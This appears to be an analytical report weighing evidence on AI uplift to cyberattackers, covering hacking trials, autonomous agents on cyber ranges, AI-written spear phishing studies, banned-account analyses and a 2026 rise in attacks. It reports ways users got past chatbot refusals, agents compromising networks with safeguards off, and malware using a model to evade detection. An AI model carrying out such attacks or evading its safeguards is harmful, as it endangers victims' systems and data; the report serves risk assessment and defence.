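Each participant spent an hour attacking one practice computer using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one using a search engine and Llama 3. An attack had four phases, from finding out what the computer was running to taking full control of it. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their times using the command logs.

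| Measure | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | +22% (from 32 to 39) | −6% |
| Time saved per equivalent phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| P value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said the model reduced mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

No novice took full control of a computer in either hour, so all of the novices' gain came in the earlier phases. The nine minutes are an average over people who reached the same checkpoint in both hours. Comparing people with themselves avoids the usual bias in finishers' times, but it leaves out anyone who reached a checkpoint only with the model, and these people may have benefited most. However, Wan and colleagues say the phases novices completed faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

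A bigger problem is that everyone used the model second. Randomizing which computer people attacked first controlled for any difference in difficulty between the two, but not for practice. Novices could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which was still fresh after a break of only five to ten minutes. The results look like a practice effect, since the novices, who had the most to learn, improved and the experts did not. But a model that mainly helps novices would produce the same pattern.

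Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. When a session ran late, people may have felt more time pressure in the hour with the model, although they still had the full hour. One participant waited for the model to finish its long answers so that the researchers would have a complete record. The trial also had no third group that spent both hours without the model, which would have shown how much novices improve through practice alone. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

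The trial also covers only the 62 people who completed both hours, out of the 85 Meta had scheduled. Anyone who gave up during the first hour would be missing from the results.

The clearest finding is that novices reported significantly less mental effort with the model. This was the only survey question on which either group significantly favoured the model after correction for multiple comparisons. The novices could compare it with similar work they had just done without the model, although practice would also have made the second hour feel easier. People who reported less effort were hardly more likely to have saved time (r = 0.13). Both measures are rough, but this is some evidence that a model can make work less tiring without making it much faster, which a trial that measured only time would not detect.

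### RAND's trial of chatbots

A later trial avoided the problem of practice by putting people with and without AI in separate groups. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial from RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours, much longer than in Meta's trial.

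Almost nobody finished the harder chains of challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and neither, generally, were the differences in completing whole chains.

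The trial was too small to give precise results for either group. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20 points on the difference in their completion rates. A rise of 18 points is therefore compatible with no effect or with an effect of nearly 40 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues therefore say there is limited evidence that novices benefit more.

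Other studies differ on who benefits most. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied low-skill attackers who rely on other people's code. In the trial, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with code from language models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The result was weaker when the researchers estimated the effect on each task separately and combined the estimates. By that method, a person with the code had a 59% chance of getting further than a person without it (interval 46% to 72%, where 50% means no difference).

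Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had it. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

Results from a hacking competition point the other way. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been better to begin with. Skilled people may also get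 more from an agent because they notice sooner when it is going wrong.

### How much time the novices saved

The 2.2 figure covers only people who completed a challenge, so it has the finisher bias that affects many trials. A hypothetical example with numbers that roughly match RAND's results shows how far off the figure could be.

Suppose each group had 40 novices. Without AI, 12 finish the easiest chain, in 5.5 hours on average. With AI, 19 finish, in 2.5 hours on average, or 2.2 times as fast. Seven of those 19 would have failed without AI. If those seven took four hours each, the other 12 averaged about 1.6 hours, so AI made them 3.4 times as fast. If the seven took 1.5 hours each, perhaps because they let the chatbot do most of the work, the other 12 averaged about 3.1 hours, so AI made them only 1.8 times as fast.

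The eight-hour limit probably also makes the time saving look smaller than it is. It excludes novices who would have needed longer to finish, and they are probably more common without AI, so unaided novices look faster than they are.

Restricted mean survival time, which counts everyone, gives a smaller effect. In the example, with an eight-hour cut-off, it is 7.3 hours without AI and 5.4 hours with it, a reduction of about a quarter.

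### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step. Hong and colleagues found something similar in the laboratory, where a larger share of people with models than without them began each of the later tasks.

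If this interpretation is right, AI could increase the number of successful attacks without helping with the difficult parts. Suppose 100 novices start a chain of four questions. Without AI, half pass the first question, and 60% of those who reach each later question pass it, so about 11 people finish. If AI raises the share who pass the first question to 75% and changes nothing else, about 16 finish.

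That assumes the 25 extra people do as well on the later questions as everyone else. If only 30% of them get past each one, fewer than one of the 25 finishes on average, and the total barely changes. So it matters whether early success gives people lasting skills and motivation or only delays their quitting. On RAND's harder chains, almost everyone who got past the start still failed later.

The same pattern could appear even if AI had no effect on motivation. Nearly everyone attempts the first question but few reach the last, so an equal benefit at every step would be easier to detect at the start. As may have happened in the laboratory trial, AI may also have helped weaker participants reach the later questions, which would hide some of its benefit on those questions. A trial could separate these explanations by taking AI away from some participants after the first question. If they still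 got further than participants who never had AI, they would have kept some of the skill or motivation.

RAND advises companies to prepare for the possibility of more persistent attackers. A company may be relying on its systems being confusing without realising it, because an unskilled intruder who gets confused may give up or try somewhere else. If AI helps that intruder past the confusion, the company needs defences that work against someone who keeps going. RAND therefore also tells security teams to keep fixing known vulnerabilities. Fixing a vulnerability removes that way in however patient the attacker is, whereas a confusing system only delays them.

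The trial alone is weak evidence that AI makes people more persistent, because motivation was inferred from how far they got. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned that AI is making real attackers more persistent, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

### Time lost to refusals

Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial had a chatbot refuse to answer them at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial measured time savings with these safeguards in place, so AI might have saved people more time if it had never refused.

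Developers have since made some models refuse much more often. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a person would need an average of about 12 attempts to get an answer from Astra and between two and three to get one from the older model. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a trick that works can often reuse it, while someone without one may never get an answer.

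An attacker can also avoid most refusals by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. One model occasionally refused, and the testers dealt with this by asking again a few times. For a determined attacker, the main drawback of using an open-weight model may therefore be that it is several months behind the best closed models.

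### Agents that do the work

Participants in Meta's and RAND's trials used chatbots. In Meta's, for example, they copied commands and results between the model and the practice computer. An agent runs each command itself, feeds the result back to the model and continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

Early agents were not much use for this. In Meta's 2024 tests, Llama 3 could identify what was running on a network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. After their trial, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, including some that almost nobody had completed with a chatbot and eight hours. The researchers' instructions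 contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

The result fits with other tests of the same models. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 could solve half of the hacking tasks that take human experts about three hours.

When a person does the work, an attempt fails if it takes longer than they are willing to spend, but with an agent they only have to set it up and check on it occasionally. Suppose would-be attackers are willing to spend four hours on average, and the same share of those remaining gives up each hour. About 14% would keep working for eight hours, while 78% would sit and watch an agent for one hour. Even fewer would quit if they could leave the agent running.

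On RAND's harder challenges, the agent does more than save time, because people with chatbots could not complete them in eight hours. The easiest chain is a better example of pure time savings, since some novices could finish it without AI. In both cases, the agent does most of the work that might bore or discourage a person.

No novices took part in the retest, so it does not show how many would get the agent working. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find installing Claude Code daunting, although chatbots can help with that too. The closest evidence on novices comes from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), in which one of the researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, used an unfamiliar agent framework on five competition challenges. The engineer solved all but the one that human competitors also solved least often. One person's results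 can't establish a success rate, but they show that lack of hacking experience is not always a barrier.

Attackers who use AI can partly substitute money for patience. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Each doubling of the computing power used added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau in the range tested. Someone unwilling to spend another week on an attack might well pay another $100 for computing power.

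AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In its mid-2026 tests, a long run on that attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the cheapest model for the price of one with Opus. However, the cheapest model did not get as far, and repeating a run doesn't help if the model fails at the same step every time. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then made no further progress.

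### What happens without a defender

Agents have since succeeded on much harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker.

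The network had automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. RAND's challenges also used vulnerable systems with no active defenders. These tests show that an agent can get in if nobody interferes, a condition that may hold for some neglected systems but not for a well-run company.

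A test without defenders can't measure how much speed matters. Both OpenAI models succeeded every time in the test, so they would look equally dangerous if compared only on success rate. But if a security team had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice about 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one lasting 42.6 hours. The faster model would be about four times as likely to finish undetected.

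The tests may also overstate how fast agents would be in practice. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so they could try one thing after another. A real security team might lock an agent out within minutes if it set off that many alerts, and a quieter approach would probably take longer. The team could also fix the weakness halfway through the attack. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders, but these are more complicated and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

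Tests of attackers alone leave out defenders' use of AI. If AI helps a company notice intruders sooner or fix weaknesses faster, it could cancel some of the attackers' time savings. For now, defenders may be gaining less than attackers. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

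## Phishing experiments

In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message, usually an email, to get someone to click on a link, reveal a password or send money. Attackers usually send the same text to thousands of people. In spear phishing, they tailor the message to one person, for example by mentioning their research, which means looking up each target and writing a separate message. Unlike the harder hacking challenges, this takes no rare skill, and people did it long before AI. A model that writes no better than a skilled person could still remove most of the labour, which makes phishing the clearest test of whether saved labour alone adds to harm.

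### Equal click rates with less work

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the main early comparison. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, for what they called a study of targeted marketing emails. A quarter got ordinary spam, edited to get through email filters, and a quarter got an email written by human experts. For everyone else, GPT-4o searched the web for information about the person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email. In half of those cases, a human checked the email and could correct it before it was sent.

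The table shows how many people clicked, along with the profit estimates from the published version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

| Message | Clicked | Assumed human time per message | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 min | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 min | $1.20 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 min | $98.00 |
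| AI with human checks | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $39.70 |

The equal click rates are less reliable than they appear. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the expert and AI rates is about 28 percentage points. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those emails clicked, which implies a rate of about 38% for the other 13. The error may have raised the experts' click rate, or the gap may be due to chance.

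The time saving is much larger. Two of the researchers manually researched and wrote emails to four people, which took about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. The study gives two figures for the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work, 2 minutes 41 seconds and 4 minutes 24 seconds. With either figure, AI saved roughly 90% of the labour. Without human checks, each email cost about four cents. Four people is a tiny sample, but a better measurement is very unlikely to reverse a gap this wide.

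### What the profit estimate assumes

In these estimates, profit is what an attacker earns beyond the pay from an ordinary job. The figures in the table assume that a successful attack brings in $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, and that the attacker could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. At the US average wage of $34.55, only the two AI methods make a profit. If the payment rate is also lowered to 0.6%, none of the four methods does. Heiding and colleagues took the payment rates from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figures for crime.

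The comparison with human experts is probably too favourable to AI. It counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email sent, but the experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to their whole group. Spreading those 30 minutes over 24 people raises the experts' profit from $1.20 an hour to about $80, not far below the AI's $98. Heiding and colleagues expect that a shared email would work badly on a larger and more varied audience, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

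An attacker also needs the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to build, worth $16,120. Under the assumptions in the table, an attacker would recover that amount after about 9,900 targets. They say the AI system becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets, but their published figures give roughly 16,000 at the global wage. Someone who obtained a ready-made tool would avoid most of this cost.

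### A larger study with weaker models

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, reports a much larger test. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of people, compared with 24.2% for emails that a senior researcher personalised by hand. Generic emails got about 4%, whether a human or a model wrote them.

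This study therefore did not find that AI matched a skilled human. However, it used small models that an attacker could run privately, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study involving Heiding, also found that human-written emails did better, with click rates of up to 79% compared with 44% for GPT-4. Today's leading models would probably do better than those in either study, but no large comparison with human experts has measured by how much.

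The automated system still saved labour. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, while the system took about 45 seconds of computing time and cost less than $0.03. At those rates, the researcher needed about 29 minutes of skilled work per click, while each click from the automated system's emails cost about 30 cents. Even at a wage of $2.25 an hour, the researcher's clicks would cost more than three times as much. The AI's emails were less than half as successful, but they were so much cheaper that an attacker with thousands of targets would still prefer them.

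Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, and these people were also more likely to click on generic ones. About 6% of them clicked on generic emails, so AI personalisation raised their click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

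Click rates also depend heavily on the audience. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked. They had no human-written emails for comparison and did not measure time, so the study does not test whether AI matches humans with less work. It does suggest the 54% click rate in the first study is unusually high.

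### Why cheaper messages create new victims

Many people have weak passwords and poor defences, yet most go years without being robbed online. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that this is because someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, so having some profitable victims among them is not enough. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally open a bank account, for example, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

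*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort regardless of the number of targets from attacks that take effort for each target. An attacker using the second kind reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims who are worth more than average. Spear phishing used to require this effort for each target.

As a hypothetical example of reduced effort, suppose that 1% of phishing messages lead to a payment, whether a person or a model writes them. At $10 an hour, a message that takes half an hour to write by hand costs $5. With AI, it takes three minutes and costs $0.50.

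| Target | Number of people | Gain per victim | Profit per message by hand | Profit per message with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | 1,000 | $2,000 | $15.00 | $19.50 |
| Office workers | 20,000 | $300 | −$2.00 | $2.50 |
| Students | 50,000 | $40 | −$4.60 | −$0.10 |

A message is worth sending if the gain per victim is more than the cost per message divided by the success rate. That threshold is $500 by hand and $50 with AI. An attacker working by hand therefore writes only to the directors and finds ten victims in 500 hours. With AI, the office workers are worth attacking too. In the same 500 hours, the attacker can write to all the directors and 9,000 office workers and find 100 victims. Comparing success rates would show no uplift, because the rate is 1% in both cases.

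*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to hacking. In its model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals mostly ignore the smaller program. If AI makes the preparation cheap enough, the smaller program becomes worth attacking.

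Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to let criminals tailor attacks to each victim, which used to take too much labour. To test this, they had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for sensitive information. A model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but a person spending ten seconds on each email would need almost 1,400 hours.

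### Whether writing was the costly step

All of this assumes that writing and research account for much of the effort and expense of an attack, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) doubt in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They note that reported phishing did not clearly rise after ChatGPT appeared, but one count fell suddenly in 2023 when Freenom, a service that gave away website addresses, closed its free programme. They infer that writing emails is probably not what limits attackers, who also need websites, other infrastructure and expertise. If so, making writing easier changes little, and criminals have little reason to adopt AI quickly.

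In the invented example, suppose that 20% of people click and that the attacker then spends two hours on each of them trying to get a payment. This adds $4 to the cost of every message. With AI, a message to an office worker now costs $4.50 and brings in $3 on average, so the attacker still writes only to directors, and AI raises the profit on those messages without creating new victims. Heiding and colleagues leave this follow-up work out of their estimate and acknowledge that the omission probably makes phishing look too profitable.

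Scammers may not want convincing emails. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that attackers lose money on people who respond but never pay. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use this argument to explain why some scam emails are obvious, since a ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most gullible. A model that writes more believable emails would then attract more people who waste the scammer's time. But this matters less if AI also handles the follow-up, and Heiding and Lermen argue that models can hold long, trust-building conversations with many victims at once.

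The objection is strongest for ordinary phishing, where an attacker reuses one text, so writing took almost no effort per victim even before AI. It is weaker for spear phishing, which is hard to track using total phishing counts. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If the 0.1% figure is roughly right, a tenfold rise in spear phishing would increase the total number of phishing emails by less than 1%.

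Better evidence would come from records of how criminals spend their time, such as leaked chats or files that police seize. If most of the hours go to moving money or talking to victims, Lukošiūtė and Swanda are probably right about the bottleneck. Researchers could also track who receives personalised emails. If the profit argument is right, spear phishing should spread to small firms and ordinary people who were not worth the effort before. If the objection is right, the targets should stay much the same. Researchers could also test whether attacks increase when models get cheaper or only when website addresses do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may be adopting AI gradually, so the lack of an early rise does not settle the question.

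### When one success is enough

The profit argument applies poorly to attacks meant to kill many people. A phisher can send thousands of messages and profit from the few that work, but a person planning a biological attack might make one attempt over several months. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a model's mistakes ruin 10% of attempts, a criminal who attacks in bulk loses only 10% of the value. But in a ten-step plan with the same error rate at each step, the chance that every step succeeds falls by about 65%.

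An attacker with very few targets also cares more about the quality of the emails than about saving labour. At the click rates Czybik and colleagues found, and assuming that people decide independently, an attacker who wrote to ten people by hand would have a 94% chance of getting at least one click. Using AI would lower that to 65% and save only 70 minutes. Heiding and colleagues likewise prefer full automation except when an attacker wants to reach one particular person. They exclude espionage and destructive attacks from their profit estimate because the payoff is not money, but they still expect AI to save time in those attacks.

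Sending more emails can help even an attacker who needs only one success. A single stolen account may be enough to get into a company's network, and 30 automated emails at a 10% click rate would have a 96% chance of producing at least one click. Phishing could therefore be a low-effort first step in a serious cyberattack, though the later steps might still fail.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley argues that trying to stop every possible attack makes no sense against criminals who need a profit, but is appropriate where security has to be very high. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens cannot assume that nobody will attack it just because an attack would be unprofitable. For attackers who do not need a profit, saved labour matters only if it leads more of them to start, keeps them from giving up or lets them finish before someone stops them, and phishing experiments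 measure none of these effects.

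## What is seen of real attackers

If saving time adds to harm, the effect should eventually appear in what criminals and spies do. Reports of cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and British officials said that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not more inventive. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but nobody collected the records of real attacks to test it, and other explanations could account for part of the rise.

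### What developers, agencies and regulators can count

AI developers can read what a banned user asked their models to do, but they often cannot see whether the attack worked or what the user did with other tools. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Developers also know only about the people they catch, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer.

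Government cyber agencies hear from victims, so they know more about the damage but may not know whether the attacker used AI. Their totals also depend on what they count. According to CPO Magazine, the NCSC's 2025 report covered 1,727 tips about incidents and 429 cases in which it intervened. Both numbers were similar to the previous year's, but "nationally significant" incidents rose from 89 to 204.

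Regulators that collect breach reports have more consistent figures, because the law requires companies to report. But these figures leave out failed attacks, and one successful attack can produce many reports. None of these sources shows how many hours attackers worked, and people who gave up before attacking anyone rarely appear in them.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed study of banned users. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or human investigators found them. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who relied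 heavily on Claude and did little to hide their activity.

Most of them used AI to prepare for attacks:

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

The drop from 560 accounts writing malicious software to 54 moving through a network may overstate how many attackers gave up or failed. Some users may have done the later work by hand or with another model, and Anthropic may have banned others before they got that far.

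The study gives each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the AI could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If each half contained about the same number of accounts, random variation would explain a difference of only about seven percentage points. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The rise could also exaggerate the change in risk if many accounts had been just below the cut-off, since a small increase in their scores would have moved them into the higher category.

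Attackers also shifted their use of AI towards work inside networks they had already entered. Looking up a victim's user accounts became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. The summary of Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that AI can now do the work inside a network for less sophisticated attackers. The least skilled users applied AI to about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled to about 20.

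However, Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools. An expert who hands the whole job to an agent with a one-line instruction could look like a beginner. This makes it hard to tell whether AI gave a novice a new ability or saved an expert effort.

The study counts 13,873 uses of attack techniques, but it does not measure how long each took, how long it would have taken without Claude, or how many victims each user reached.

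One case shows how an attacker can save labour without using an unusually wide range of techniques. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on organisations in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but it got the maximum risk score because the agent did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions, but it does not show how many targets the same people would have reached by hand.

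### The rise in autumn 2026

In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) described a similar situation on 3 November.

Three weeks later, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes their explanation that the change was in "how quickly and persistently threat actors can conduct attacks" at low cost. Attackers were combining automated tools originally built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the officials thought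 good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen.

Johnson also reports an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

The NCSC officials described a rise but gave no number. Japan has published figures, in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"):

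| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the average for April to June. Between the start of April and 16 October, the Commission received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. The table does not show how many attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches.

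The number of reports can also differ from the number of attacks. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same breach. The Commission also counts suspected breaches and dates them by when the report arrived, so an attack from the summer could appear in October. The figures are preliminary and leave out industries that report through other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications.

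Double reporting may have grown in the autumn. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, cites a private survey that found fewer than ten breaches a month at cloud providers until the summer, but 52 in November. An attack on one provider that month affected about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

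Even so, duplicates probably do not explain the whole rise, because September's figure was already well above the spring level and other countries also reported more breaches. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms that reported increases of 30% to 100% since the previous year. These firms mainly see their own clients and benefit from demand for their services, so the survey is weak evidence of the exact size of the increase. But some were turning customers away, which suggests the extra work was real.

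### "Productivity gains" as reassurance

Before this rise, developers often stressed that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster. In January 2025, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described government-backed hackers who were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities" with the company's Gemini model. That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

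Both companies presented this partly as good news. OpenAI reported the lack of new tactics under the heading "Progress against cyber operations", where it also said that its models had consistently refused certain requests. Some journalists went further. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* said that hackers had achieved only "productivity gains". Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, was more careful and kept Google's qualification by ending the headline with "yet".

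The reassurance is reasonable if the worry is about attacks that existing defences cannot stop. But many companies take months to fix known weaknesses, and until they do, they rely partly on nobody finding them.

Suppose a company leaves a weakness open for three months, and attackers come across it at random, once every five years on average. The chance that an attacker finds it before it is fixed is about 5%. If AI makes searching so much easier that attackers come across it once a month on average, the chance rises to 95%, even though the method of attack is the same.

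The NCSC's description shows how two meanings of "capability" can cause confusion. Martin quotes the agency as saying that the tools used by AI agents "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but also that the software contributes to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the first is about which techniques exist and the second is about how much an attacker can get done with them. Google and OpenAI's reassurances were mostly about which techniques exist.

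Google later treated novel uses of AI as the sign of a more serious threat. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) said that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" but had begun to deploy malware that calls on a language model while it runs. But novelty was a poor guide to immediate harm. One of the programs, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, but it was still experimental and could not break into a victim's device. Google did find Russian government hackers using another of the programs against Ukraine.

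In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, this time in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software.

The best defence of the original reassurance is that nearly two years passed between Google's first report and the NCSC's announcement of a marked rise. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate of nationally significant incidents in Britain had stayed fairly steady since October 2025. If small time savings were enough to produce many more serious attacks, the increase should arguably have started sooner. Perhaps help with writing code and researching targets did not remove the main bottleneck, and attacks increased only once agents could do most of the work.

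That would be a good reason to doubt that every hour saved adds much risk, but not to treat productivity gains as harmless in general. The NCSC had forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of threat. The autumn rise fits this forecast, and anyone who expected no increase in attacks because there were no new techniques was probably wrong.

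### How much of the rise comes from saved time

Unlike RAND's hacking trials, these records have no control group. Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened in October 2026 without AI, so the size of the rise does not measure uplift.

Better detection could explain part of the ninefold rise, but not plausibly all of it. Victims would have had to notice or report no more than about 11% of breaches in the spring, even if they caught and reported all of them in October. Several smaller changes could together explain the rise. If victims noticed twice as large a share of breaches and each breach produced three times as many reports, the total would rise sixfold without any more attacks. A 50% increase in attacks would explain the rest.

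AI-assisted attacks may also be easier to notice. The NCSC officials said that agents are easy to detect for now because they create a lot of suspicious activity. If agents have replaced quieter human attackers in some cases, reports could rise faster than attacks.

Developers were also using AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, which added to the supply of known weaknesses. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Attackers can learn from each published fix what to look for in systems whose owners have not installed it. Some of the rise may therefore come from flaws that defenders found with AI, even if attackers worked no faster.

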